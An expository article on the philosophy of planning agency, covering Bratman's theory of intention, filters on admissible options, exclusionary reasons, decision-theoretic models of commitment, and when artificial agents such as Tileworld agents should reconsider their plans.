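# Planning agency: how adopted purposes constrain later decisions, and when they make an agent look irrational

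## What is a planning agent, and what is its agenda?

A planning agent forms plans about its future conduct and treats them as settled when it decides other things. For example, someone who decides in March to move house in June stops deliberating about whether to move. She considers which removal firm to hire, and she turns down a trip that falls in the same week. The philosophy of intention studies this capacity as a feature of minds. The theory of dynamic choice, a branch of decision theory, studies sequences of choices in which early decisions affect later ones. Both fields examine how far an earlier decision should bind the agent later, and whether an agent makes a mistake by abandoning its own plan.

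Many creatures act on purpose without planning in this sense. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Moore on Intention and Volition* (1994), suggests that cats may be among them, and that beliefs and desires may be enough to explain what they do. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and a desire inclines the agent to bring something about. Together they also explain much of human action. A woman wants to signal for a cab, believes that raising her arm will do it, and raises her arm. Donald Davidson built an influential theory on such explanations in 1963, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) recounts. On that theory, to say that she raised her arm with the intention of signalling is just to say that this desire and belief explain the movement, so her intention is not a further state of mind.

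Intentions for the future are harder to fit in. A man may intend to write a book review before he has opened the book, when there is not yet any action for his intention to explain. Davidson came to accept that such intentions exist in their own right. One could still try to analyze them as combinations of desires and beliefs, for instance as a very strong desire to write the review plus a belief that one will. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the book that set out his planning theory of intention, Bratman (1987) started instead from intentions for the future. He asked what role they play in a person's life and concluded that they are typically parts of larger plans.

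### Why an intention is more than a strong desire

Bratman's case rests on three facts about intentions: they control conduct, they have inertia, and they serve as inputs to further reasoning. Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* quotes these as the main challenge to the older view. In Bratman's own example, a traveller intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. When the time comes, he will normally set off without weighing his desires again. Until then, he will tend not to reconsider, and he will need to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. A desire to be home on Sunday, even his strongest desire, need not have any of these effects, because he could have it and still be deciding what to do.

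Intentions also have to fit together in a way that desires do not. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman points out that he can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, without being irrational, but that it would be irrational to intend both. He calls an agent's intentions strongly consistent if they could all go into one overall plan that the agent could carry out in a world where its beliefs are true. The requirement is practical, because a set of intentions that cannot all succeed is no use for coordination.

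The same paper contains a case that critics later used against its view. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and is rewarded for hitting the target in either. The player knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. Going for both is sensible, since each shot is difficult and two attempts improve the odds of hitting one. Yet if the player intends to hit each target, the intentions fail the consistency test. Bratman concludes that the player intends only to try. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies intention-like states unnecessarily. One alternative is to treat consistency as a real demand that other considerations can outweigh. This weakens the contrast with desire but does not remove it, because nobody thinks that wanting both basketball and a finished paper needs an excuse.

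Philosophers disagree about whether intentions are ultimately made up of desires and beliefs, as Sinhababu holds. The dispute matters less than it seems for most questions about keeping and dropping plans. Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that a designer has reason to treat intentions separately from mere desires in a system, because the two do different jobs, whatever intentions consist of.

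On Bratman's picture, an agent deliberates, forms an intention, and then turns from ends to means. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, challenges this order using reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn the value of actions from their results. In one family of reinforcement learning models, an agent plans by simulating chains of actions and outcomes before it chooses anything, so it weighs ends and means together and planning is part of deciding. Experiments with two-stage choices partly support this, since people's first choices vary with what the second stage is likely to offer. This fairly corrects the idea that agents consider means only after fixing the end. But it does not explain why an agent that has run the simulation and chosen should then refrain from reconsidering, and the rest of Bratman's theory depends on that restraint.

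### Why limited agents plan, and why their plans have gaps

An agent with unlimited powers could perhaps do without plans and make each decision only when it arises. Decision theory describes a choice in terms of expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that option. The formula is EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where a is the option, o ranges over the outcomes, the probabilities P come from the agent's beliefs, and the values U come from its desires. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, allow that an ideal agent might recalculate this at every instant for every option. A real agent needs time for the calculation, and the world keeps changing in the meantime, sometimes in ways that invalidate the assumptions the agent started from.

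This is the first of Bratman's two answers in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). People are not "frictionless deliberators", and deciding ahead lets them think calmly about what to do at a moment when they will have no time to think. A plan also leaves them less to think about while they carry it out. In a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram gives the example of Timna, who plans to study for the next two hours and so doesn't need to consider films, the gym or a shift at the restaurant where she used to work.

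The second answer is coordination, with other people and with oneself. Because the traveller has settled on a flight, his wife can plan to meet it and he can arrange the rest of the weekend around it. Ferrero (2022), in *Introduction to Part 7* of a handbook on the philosophy of agency, traces the need for self-coordination to the fact that nobody can act directly on a distant time. An agent can care now about a house that will take two years to build, but it has to build the house through many small acts over that time, most of which are pointless unless the later ones follow. Since nearly any large goal has to be reached this way, Bratman calls the ability to settle on coordinating plans a kind of universal means, useful whatever one wants.

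The same limits that make plans useful also make it wasteful to plan every detail in advance. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman gives the example of planning to visit his sister in Boston next month. He needs to buy a plane ticket fairly soon, but he can decide later how to get from the airport to her house, partly because working it out now would take effort and partly because he will know more then. Bratman and his co-authors (1988) distinguish two kinds of gaps in plans. A plan has temporal gaps when it leaves some periods open, as when a lecturer knows what she will do until her meeting ends but hasn't thought about the time between then and collecting her child from school. It has structural gaps when it fixes an end but not the means, as when she has decided to buy a certain book but not which route to take or which card to use.

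Gaps of the second sort save effort and also keep other plans possible. If the lecturer plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can still plan to buy the book, as long as she doesn't plan to pay for it with cash. An agent with partial plans must eventually fill them in, though, a demand Bratman calls means-end coherence. At any moment, the plan must contain as much detail as the agent believes it needs by then to succeed. As the agent fills in a plan, the plans already made rule out some options, so a traveller who has arranged to see a friend on Sunday afternoon does not consider taking the afternoon limousine.

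It is unclear how much of ordinary life has this form. Millgram remarks that mobile phones have got people so used to rearranging things almost minute by minute that they scarcely have plans. These people would say that they are filling in a loose plan, but anyone waiting to meet them may disagree.

### The three parts of an agenda

There is no established term for everything an agent has taken on in this way, so "evaluative agenda" serves here as a working label. It covers the purposes, action structures and schedule conditions an agent has adopted in light of what it values. One example illustrates all three. A translator agrees with a publisher to deliver 300 pages in 20 weeks. The novel accounts for 285 pages, and the other 15 are an afterword she will write herself. At full pace she produces 15 pages a week, and the afterword goes no faster than the rest.

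The translator's *purpose*, an end adopted for a long stretch of time, is to bring out this novel in her own language. The *action structure* is the arrangement of steps and means for achieving that purpose: drafting the chapters, checking the dialect words with a native speaker, and writing the afterword. A step can be either a means to an action or part of the action itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* illustrates the difference with a salad. Buying the watercress is a means to making the salad, while chopping the nuts is already part of making it. Similarly, drafting chapter three is part of translating the novel, while calling the native speaker is a means to it. It is less clear whether the afterword is part of what the translator set out to do or an extra that came with the contract.

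A *schedule condition* sets the time, deadline, order or occasion for a step. The translator has one explicit schedule condition, delivery by the end of week 20, and may have looser ones. Cariani notes that a plan can fix the order of some steps without giving any of them a time: a cook has to buy the food before cooking it, but it doesn't matter whether the pasta or the oil goes into the trolley first. Similarly, the translator may want a full draft before she starts the afterword but have no view about which week that should be.

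All of this is distinct from what she values. Suppose she cares about good prose, finding readers for neglected writers, a steady income and time with her family. Those values led her to this contract, but they would have supported a different novel or a year of teaching just as well, and they would also have supported the same novel on a slower timetable.

Bratman used cases of this kind against Davidson, who had come to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. If that means "more desirable than any alternative", an agent facing two equally good options can never intend either, and is stuck like Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bales of hay. If it means only "no less desirable than any alternative", the agent can intend both at once, even when it knows that it cannot do both. Either way, the agent still has to settle on one option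 after evaluating them. The same problem arises without exact ties. Two careers may be so different that neither is better and they are not equal either, and then a slightly higher salary in one does not decide the matter. Philosophers call such options "on a par".

An agent can therefore change its agenda without changing its values, or come to value new things and keep its agenda, at least for a while.

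### The translator's week off

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. It can change with mood or information, and having one does not by itself commit the agent to anything. *Akrasia* is acting against one's own present judgement of what is best, as when a smoker concludes that he ought to quit but lights another cigarette. Whether akrasia is the same as weakness of will is a separate debate.

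*Reconsideration* means reopening a question that an intention had settled. *Revision* means replacing the intention and making the remaining plans consistent with the new one. Cariani illustrates the difference with someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical and then learns that a favourite artist is playing in Washington. Rethinking the weekend is reconsideration, and the person may well still choose the musical. If they choose the concert, they begin revision and have to cancel the New York hotel.

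By the end of week 4, the translator has finished 60 pages. She has 240 pages and 16 weeks left, which is exactly enough time at 15 pages a week. At the start of week 5, she wants to take the week off. If she does, she will have time for only 225 pages in the remaining 15 weeks and will be 15 pages short at the deadline.

Whether it would be irrational of her to take it depends on more than the arithmetic. If she still intends to deliver all 300 pages by week 20, but believes that she can't work faster and won't have the time, her plans no longer fit her beliefs. If she stays in bed on Monday morning while thinking it would be better to work, that is a different fault. But she may have reconsidered and changed part of her plan. The shortfall is exactly as long as the afterword, which the publisher may not care about, and the delivery date may be less firm than it looks. She may also be telling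 herself these things because she is tired. Even if a changed plan would suit her values as well as the old one, having adopted the old one may give her a reason to stick to it.

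## How do adopted plans limit what is decided later?

On Bratman's account, the translator would not normally compare a week off with a week's work, because her plan already rules out the week off. The case of the traveller who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening shows how a plan can rule out an option.

He still needs a way to get to the airport, and means-end coherence requires him to find one in time. He thinks of the afternoon limousine, a cab and a bus. His plan to meet a friend rules out the limousine, which leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting. He starts weighing speed and convenience against cost only at this point.

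Celano (2012), in *Law, Plans and Practical Rationality*, describes means-end coherence as a standard of relevance and consistency as a standard of admissibility. The two can conflict. Suppose a traveller plans to meet a friend and get to the airport, but the friend is free only at six and nothing that leaves after six reaches the airport in time. The traveller still needs a way to get there, but none is admissible because leaving earlier would mean missing the friend, so he has to change one of his plans.

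In the architecture that Bratman and colleagues designed for artificial agents, options come from two sources. One component looks for ways to complete existing plans, and another proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings, as when someone offers a traveller a concert ticket for Sunday night. Both kinds of option go through the same filter for compatibility with existing plans, and the agent deliberates about those that pass. A separate override lets it consider some that fail.

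Plans also affect what an agent takes for granted. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, distinguishes planning *towards* an end from planning *from* it. The traveller plans towards being home when he books a cab, and from being home when he agrees to a meeting in San Francisco on Monday morning. The translator might only plan towards her end, working to deliver in week 20 without being confident enough to book a holiday for week 21. Planning from an end requires some belief that one will achieve it. Millgram recounts Gilbert Harman's observation that a man is joking if he says his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery.

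### What the filter lets through

Let P be the agent's existing plans, B its beliefs, and O the options that have come up. The admissible options are:

A(P, B) = {o ∈ O : in some possible situation where everything in B is true, the agent does o and carries out all of P}

This expresses the consistency requirement in symbols. Because plans are partial, an option passes if some way of completing them leaves room for it. Adopting a further plan can remove options from the set but can't add any. The test depends on the agent's beliefs, so if the traveller wrongly thinks the last limousine leaves at three, he will exclude a six o'clock limousine that would have suited him. If the agent's plans P already conflict with his beliefs B, no option passes, because no situation fits both. He then has to change a plan or a belief before any option can pass.

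Each part of the translator's agenda excludes different things. Her purpose of bringing out the novel in her own language excludes giving up the book for good to take a better-paid job, but little else, since she could finish it in many ways and at many times. If her action structure includes paying the native speaker out of her advance to check the dialect words, that excludes spending the whole advance on a new computer, even though the novel could still appear with those words unchecked. If a friend offered to check them for free, she could buy the computer.

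The week off is compatible with her purpose and her action structure, but it violates the schedule condition because she needs every remaining week to finish on time. If the deadline were the end of week 21, she could take week 5 off and still finish. It matters which part of an agenda blocks an option because the agent may be able to change that part and keep the rest.

A filter has to be quick to apply, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. Bratman and colleagues suggest one that blocks only options that overlap in time and place with actions the agent already intends, which a computer can often check quickly. They accept that such filters may be "leaky", letting through options that are in fact incompatible, or "clogged", blocking some that are compatible. The translator's week off could easily leak through if she has not assigned pages to particular weeks. It would then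 overlap with no specific step in her plan, and she would notice the clash only if she added up the pages. The traveller's filter would be clogged if his friend were happy to ride with him to the airport, because comparing times would still rule out the limousine.

### Framework reasons and exclusionary reasons

The traveller is still physically able to take the limousine. The philosopher Howard Sobel suggested that a decision could sometimes work like a woman handcuffing herself to the stove so that she won't answer the door, except that it happens "all in her head". In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2002) replies that such a state would not be an intention. A woman in handcuffs may want more than anything to open the door, cannot free herself if she realizes she has made a mistake, and doesn't reason from the handcuffs to further steps that would help her stay away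 from the door.

It is also hard to see how adopting a plan could simply add a reason to carry it out. In Cullity's example, a doctor has convinced a patient that a drug will cure him, when in fact it will harm him. The patient has no reason to take it. Suppose that deciding to take it gave him one, and that the harm was slight enough for this new reason to outweigh it. Then his false belief that he ought to take the drug would become true just because he had decided to take it. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping.

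Cullity argues that a decision can instead take a reason away. Someone finds Melbourne and Tasmania equally good places for a holiday, has a decisive reason not to visit both, and decides on Tasmania. When a friend then offers him some spare maps, he has a reason to take the map of Tasmania but no longer has sufficient reason to take the one of Melbourne. Melbourne is as attractive as before, but that is no longer enough, because he is going to Tasmania and shouldn't visit both. The decision has this effect only if he will act on it.

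Bratman says that plans provide "framework reasons", which help determine which options are relevant and admissible. These reasons have force because planning as a whole helps satisfy the agent's rational desires. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described another way to limit deliberation without adding weight to any option. An *exclusionary reason* is a reason not to act for certain other reasons. In *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Heuer (2023) gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a person for lunch but is a bit tired and has a neighbour who is giving a nice brunch. The tiredness and the brunch are good reasons to skip the lunch, and the promise neither cancels nor outweighs them, but the person should not skip it for those reasons. Raz allows the agent to think about excluded reasons but not to act on them.

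Bratman's filter removes options, whereas an exclusionary reason removes considerations. In another of Heuer's examples, a parent promises to choose a school based only on the child's interests. The parent may still choose the cheap school nearby if it is the best one for the child, but not because of the low fees or the short commute. For the traveller, by contrast, the filter rules out the limousine, however cheap it is, but cost is still a good reason to prefer the bus to the cab.

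Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, notes that Raz describes someone who has decided as refusing to look for further arguments, which goes beyond refusing to act on them. Hatzistavrou concludes that a sound decision is also a reason not to reconsider. To reconsider is to weigh the reasons again while being willing to change one's mind, so the agent can still think about those reasons in other ways. For example, an academic decides to raise an issue at one of this year's senate meetings, even though it will irritate the vice-chancellor. When he chooses which meeting, he can take the irritation into account again and avoid October. A theory of partial plans has to allow this, because a consideration that was too weak to defeat a plan may still help the agent fill in its details.

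Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, builds an account of decisions on Raz's idea, which he thinks work on intentions had neglected. He argues that a past decision gives the agent a reason to skip fresh deliberation only if she has grounds to believe that she would reach the same conclusion again, so she relies on her earlier judgement being right. Bratman requires less. Because leaving things settled is generally useful, he thinks it can be reasonable to carry on even when reconsidering would have changed the agent's mind, for instance because reconsidering would take more effort than it was worth.

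*The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* argues that a rational agent should always do what the balance of reasons favours, and that exclusionary reasons are never needed under objective norms of reasoning. This argument has less force against framework reasons, because Bratman justifies them by how they help agents who can't keep working out that balance.

### A decision theory with plans in it

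Standard decision theory has no filter: the agent picks whichever available option has the highest expected utility. Roy, in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, adds plans to a version of the theory that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. In their framework, the agent chooses among lotteries. A lottery f gives each prize x a probability f(x | t) in each state t that the world might be in. The agent isn't certain of the state but, given that it lies in some set S, assigns each state a probability p(t | S). If the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, it ranks lotteries by expected utility, where u(x, t) is the value of prize x in state t:

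E(f | S) = Σₜ p(t | S) Σₓ u(x, t) f(x | t)

Roy represents an intention as a set of prizes, any one of which would fulfil it, and a plan as a collection of such sets. A consistent plan contains no empty set. If it contains two sets, it must also contain their overlap, because someone who intends one thing and intends another must intend both. The smallest set in the plan, G, is the agent's most precise intention. If G contains several prizes, the plan is partial.

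The plan then reduces the options by what Roy calls "cleaning". The agent sets a threshold q and keeps only the lotteries that give it at least a probability q of a prize in G, whatever the state. It then chooses from these by its ordinary preferences. If q is 1, it considers only options that are certain to fulfil the plan, and if q is 0 it is an ordinary maximizer of expected utility. Suppose that someone invites the traveller to stay for a party on Sunday night, and that these figures hold in every state:

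| Option | Chance of getting home on Sunday | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stay for the party | 0 | 0.80 |
| Bus | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Cab | 0.98 | 0.65 |

He would stay at the party if he followed only his preferences. A threshold of 0.85 rules out staying, so he takes the bus. A threshold of 0.95 also rules out the bus, so he takes the cab. The set A(P, B) is less demanding because it requires only that arriving on time be possible, so it includes even a bus with a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing so.

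Roy also defines a ranking based on intentions alone. One option ranks at least as high as another if, in every state, it gives at least as good a chance of a prize in G. The corresponding utility function assigns 1 to prizes in G and 0 to all others. For the traveller, this ranking puts the cab first, the bus second and the party last, the reverse of his preferences. Cleaning is closer to Bratman's theory, in which ordinary desires still decide among the admissible options. An agent that used only the intention-based ranking would pay any fare for a slightly better chance of catching the plane. Roy acknowledges that such a separate scale is controversial, and has argued elsewhere that ideal agents don't need it.

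The ranking also leaves some options incomparable. If the cab gives the traveller a better chance in dry weather and the bus a better chance in rain, neither ranks above the other, and they do not tie. To prove that an expected utility can represent the ranking, Roy assumes that any two options can be compared, but the definition does not guarantee this.

Roy models means-end coherence separately, by "clustering". The agent divides G into different ways of achieving the plan and treats all lotteries that make the same way likely enough as one option. The traveller can then choose between a cab and a bus without comparing every cab firm in the city. Clustering reduces an infinite set of lotteries to a finite set of options, but Roy leaves open how an agent could rank the clusters in line with its preferences with little computation.

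Roy also thinks that cleaning violates one of the axioms, continuity, which requires that for any option ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. He therefore proves that expected utility can represent the agent's choices only in special cases. This seems too pessimistic, because a mixture of two options that meet the threshold also meets it, and the agent's original probabilities and utilities still rank the remaining options correctly.

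A more serious limitation is that intentions in this model concern only prizes. The model can represent the translator's purpose, but not her steps or her deadline, unless the descriptions of the prizes include them. It is also static, so it doesn't show how she fills in her plan over time.

### The objection from reinforcement learning

All of this assumes that an agent first settles on an end and then reasons about means. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* rejects that order. It argues that if planning is simulation, intentions are "at best" simultaneous with planning, and a single simulation can cover everything from getting a drink to the angle of the reaching arm.

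The disagreement about order is partly verbal, because Bratman uses "plan" for something the agent has adopted, while the paper uses "planning" for a way of working out what to do. The traveller may have imagined the journey to the airport before he chose the Sunday flight, and may even have chosen that flight because the journey looked easy. The filter requires only that once he has chosen it, he stops treating the Monday flight as an open option when he decides other things. The experiments with two-stage choices don't test this, because participants start each round with no earlier commitment to keep.

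*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026), another conference abstract, argues that reinforcement learning models fail to explain this. In its example, someone has to do an unpleasant task before Friday and can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, at a growing risk that something will prevent it. People can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it. In the models, though, every decision is about what to do next, and memory supplies only information about the options. The paper rejects three explanations that a modeller might offer: that doing the task early shows it wasn't really unpleasant, that the agent has adopted a policy that accounts for the rising risk, or that the agent has simulated the early action and stored the whole sequence as a unit. It concludes that memory must also preserve the commitment itself.

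When the risk of missing a task is high enough, that risk alone can explain why an agent does the task without delay. Suppose that doing the task costs $10, missing it costs $100, and the agent gives tomorrow's costs four-fifths of the weight of today's. If waiting a day carries a 5% risk of missing the task, the weighted cost of waiting is 0.8 × (0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $100) = $11.60, so the agent does it today and needs no intention. But if the risk is 2%, the weighted cost of waiting is only $9.44, and the agent will prefer to wait on Monday, and again on Tuesday and Wednesday. Someone who does the task on Monday anyway, because she had planned to, is responding to more than how the options look that day. A modeller could add a penalty for departing from her earlier decision, but that would come close to giving her an intention.

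The objection is stronger where it concerns ends. An agent working out the means may discover that the end is harder or more expensive to achieve than it expected. If the traveller learns that there are no buses on Sunday and that a cab costs more than his flight, he knows how to get to the airport, but he also has some reason to reconsider flying on Sunday. Bratman can accept this, since he thinks that intentions resist reconsideration but can still be revoked. But the filter saves the traveller effort only if most such discoveries don't make him reopen the plan.

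## When should a settled plan be reopened?

A plan saves effort only if deciding whether to reopen it takes less effort than deciding the original question again. Cariani treats this as a basic constraint on any rule for reconsideration. For example, a traveller who plans to leave on Sunday might learn that a cab to the airport costs more than his flight, and ask whether to rethink his departure. To answer properly, he would have to compare Sunday with Monday, check which of his other arrangements depend on Sunday, and estimate what he would gain by changing, which is most of the work of reconsidering.

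A check that takes this little effort will sometimes be wrong. If it picked out exactly the options the agent would go on to choose, the agent could skip deliberation and adopt them. So any real agent will sometimes reopen a plan only to confirm it and sometimes keep a plan it should have changed, and a good rule can only keep both errors reasonably rare.

### Habits of reconsideration

Whether an agent should reconsider a plan depends partly on what she learns. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If she learns that the theatre has closed, she has to reconsider, since she can't rationally intend to do what she believes she can't do. If she learns that the play is even better than she thought, she has no reason to reconsider. Bratman is most interested in cases between these two, such as when she arrives to find that the tickets cost more than she expected,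 though she has enough money, or hears on the way about a string quartet playing nearby. He calls such discoveries "prima facie triggers" of reconsideration.

Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what is desirable, given what the agent now knows. On that view, the intention no longer constrains her once her information changes. Bratman replies that reconsidering takes time and effort. Suppose she planned to see a play and then learns that she could hear a quartet instead. She may have booked a table near the theatre and arranged to share a taxi home, so she would have to rethink those plans too, and she can't do anything else in the meantime. If the quartet would not be enough of an improvement to justify that effort, it is reasonable for her to see the play.

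An agent usually can't tell whether reconsidering a plan would be worth the effort until she has done it. Bratman thinks she would end up "hopelessly tangled up" if she regularly stopped to deliberate about whether to deliberate. People instead rely on habits of noticing some changes and overlooking others. Bratman therefore evaluates these habits by how well they can be expected to satisfy the agent's rational desires in the long run.

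A habit that is good overall can lead to a worse decision on a particular evening. Let c be the cost of reconsidering, p the share of occasions on which it would change the plan, and g the average gain from those changes. Reconsidering every time is worthwhile if p × g > c. Suppose the theatregoer meets a small price rise on ten evenings, reconsidering costs her the equivalent of $3 each time, and on two evenings it would lead to a change worth $10. Always reconsidering would cost her $30 and gain her $20. She does better to ignore small price rises, even though she then loses a net $7 on each of those two evenings. If the changes were worth $20 each, she would do better to reconsider every time.

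Bratman's standard is looser than this comparison. He counts a habit as reasonable if its expected long-term benefit exceeds "an appropriate threshold", even if a better habit is available. He does not say where the threshold lies. If the habit meets this standard and the original decision was reasonable, then it is reasonable to keep the intention and act on it.

The benefits of a habit also go beyond the thinking it saves. A friend who knows that someone rarely reopens a lunch date will be more willing to make one and go out of her way to keep it. An author who knows that he won't treat every discouraging discovery as an excuse to rethink his book has better reason to make sacrifices for it early on. These benefits come from being known to be steady, so an agent can enjoy them even when nothing happens that might prompt reconsideration.

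### The charge of rule-worship

This justification has two tiers. The results justify the habit, and the habit justifies what the agent does on a given occasion. Rule utilitarians similarly judge moral rules by their consequences and particular acts by the rules. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that this makes no sense for someone who sees that breaking a rule would do more good, and he called following the rule in such a case "superstitious rule-worship". Suppose a man has promised something to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking the promise would have the best consequences. If he accepts the rule about promises only because of its good consequences, it is hard to see why he should follow it here.

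Bratman recognizes that his theory invites the same charge. Suppose the theatregoer's habits would take her into the play, but she clearly sees that the quartet would be enough better to justify the trouble of switching. If she values her habits only for what they bring her, she seems to have no reason to follow them in this case.

One could reply that any good habit includes an exception for obvious cases. Bratman thinks this is usually true but not guaranteed, since a habit without the exception might sometimes have better results overall. He instead limits his two-tier justification to cases in which the agent's habits determine whether she reconsiders. When it is obvious to her that changing the plan would be worth the trouble, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she must reconsider, just as she must when she learns that the theatre has closed.

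The restriction fits the requirement that the check take little effort, because an agent can notice what is obvious without calculating anything. It also keeps the theory from recommending something the agent could see was pointless. But much depends on the proviso about distrust. A tired person may find it obvious that she should give up, and she may be unable to tell at the time whether her tiredness is a special reason to distrust that judgement. Bratman's theory gives her little help with this.

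Bratman contrasts his view with an unrestricted one, on which an agent should follow a justified policy even when departing from it would obviously be better. He associates the unrestricted view with Edward McClennen's defence of resolute choice, which means carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it. Bratman rejects this view for people but suggests that it may suit the design of artificial agents. A designer can install whatever strategy works best over the long run, with or without an exception for obvious cases, and doesn't personally have to follow it when it does badly.

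This contrast holds for a machine that simply runs its rules. But if a machine could ask why it had a rule, and work out that breaking it would serve the same purpose better, it would be in much the same position as the man on the island. Smart's objection depends on whether the agent looks for a justification of both the rule and the act, and some artificial agents might do that.

### The filter override

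Bratman and colleagues had already treated the question as a design problem in 1988. Their architecture has separate stores for the agent's beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a plan library. The library contains recipes the agent knows but has not necessarily adopted, such as ways of repairing a screen.

The compatibility filter passes options that fit the agent's existing plans on to deliberation. The *filter override* runs alongside it and lists the conditions under which the agent should consider an incompatible option anyway. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the conflicting part of its plan and deliberates about whether to keep it.

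The 1988 paper calls an agent *cautious* when an incompatible option leads it to reconsider, and *bold* when it carries on. Its example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to mend a faulty display, having planned to replace the picture tube, and carries a new tube with it. The paper then varies what the robot finds on arrival:

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | What deliberation does, or would have done | Does this pay? |
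|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | Rosie turns it up, which is far cheaper | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | Rosie repairs it, but the comparison took too long | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Rosie keeps to the plan | No |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Rosie would have kept to the plan | Yes |
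| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | Rosie would have switched | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | No | Rosie would have switched, at the expense of other work | Yes |

In the last two cases, Rosie uses the inferior tube but would have chosen the better one if it had deliberated. Only the first is a mistake, because in the second, deliberating would have taken more effort than the better tube was worth. An observer who compared only the tubes would count both as mistakes.

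No override can get all six cases right. If tubes are expensive, it is sensible for Rosie to reconsider whenever it notices a possible cheaper repair, though it will waste time on some very old tubes. If new tubes are much alike, it should ignore spares, though it will occasionally miss a better one. With a more sensitive override, Rosie misses fewer improvements but wastes more time deliberating. The paper suggests that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, raising the thresholds when it notices too much fruitless deliberation and lowering them when it notices too many missed opportunities.

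If deliberation favours a new option, the agent still has to revise the rest of its plans. In *GROVE*, Leask models this step for artificial agents, using constraints and preferences on how an agent's plans might play out. The aim is to produce intentions that are good as well as consistent.

### Experiments in Tileworld

The 1988 paper left open which conditions should trigger the override. To test possible answers, Pollack and Ringuette built a simulated grid containing an agent, obstacles, loose tiles and holes (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). The agent moves horizontally or vertically and pushes tiles into holes. A hole may cover several squares, and the agent earns points for it by filling every square. New holes keep appearing while the agent works. The grid represents an office in which a robot delivers messages.

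Pollack and Ringuette gave their agent two ways of choosing a hole. It could simply pick the one worth most points, or it could estimate each hole's likely value:

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σᵢ 2 × dist(h, tᵢ))

Here dist(a, h) is the distance from the agent to the hole, and dist(h, tᵢ) is the distance from the hole to each tile needed to fill it. Doubling the tile distance roughly accounts for the walk to the tile and back. Suppose a 9-point hole is 8 steps from the agent and needs one tile, which is 5 steps from the hole. Its likely value is 9 / (8 + 10) = 0.5. A 5-point hole that is 3 steps from the agent and needs one tile, one step from the hole, has a likely value of 5 / (3 + 2) = 1. The first method selects the 9-point hole, and the second selects the 5-point hole.

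Once the agent has chosen, its override uses a much simpler comparison. A new hole reopens the choice only if

points of the new hole − points of the current goal > v

The designer sets v. A high v makes the agent bold, and a negative v lets it consider even holes worth less than its current goal. If v is minus infinity, the agent deliberates about every option and the filter has no effect.

Pollack and Ringuette acknowledged that a separate filter may be redundant "if deliberation is extremely simple", as it may be in a small grid. Cariani answers that many kinds of planning are open-ended, such as completing a half-written script or deciding when to change the subject of a conversation. Language models now handle conversation fluently, but long reasoning still takes time and computing power, so they still need a check that uses little of either.

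Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a variant of Tileworld to compare agents that differ in how often they reconsider their plans. One type reconsiders at every time step, a second waits a fixed number of steps, and a third never reconsiders until it has finished its current plan. They called the third type "bold", but Cariani prefers "stubborn". He reports that stubborn agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time deliberating, and that agents that reconsidered constantly did best when it changed very fast.

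How often an agent should deliberate depends on how quickly its world changes. Suppose a hole is six steps away, the agent fills it just by reaching it, and each step or deliberation takes one tick. The agent needs 12 ticks if it deliberates before every step, 8 if it deliberates before every third step, and 7 if it deliberates only at the start. Deliberating once is therefore fastest if the hole stays where it is. But if the hole vanishes after the agent has taken two steps, an agent that deliberated only at the start wastes four more steps walking to an empty square. One that deliberates before every third step wastes one, and one that deliberates before every step turns away at once.

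Each of these agents follows a policy that its designer fixed in advance, which is a problem when nobody knows how fast the agent's world will change. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge proposed that the agent decide when to reconsider as it runs. On each pass through its loop, their agent observes its surroundings, updates its beliefs, and uses a function to decide whether to reconsider. If so, it generates options, chooses among them, and makes a new plan if the old one is no longer suitable. Either way, it then carries out the next step of its plan.

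For the function that decides, they adapted a theory by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberating as one more action, with a value of its own. In simplified form:

value of deliberating = expected benefit − cost of the time it takes

The expected benefit of deliberating is how much better the agent expects to do by deliberating and acting on the result than by taking the next step of its current plan. The value of deliberating is this benefit minus the loss from the time it takes, and the agent deliberates if the value is positive. Suppose there is a 30% chance that deliberation would find an action worth 10 points more than the next planned step, and that the agent loses 2 points by taking the time to deliberate. The value is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so the agent deliberates. If the chance is only 10%, the value is −1, and the agent continues with its plan.

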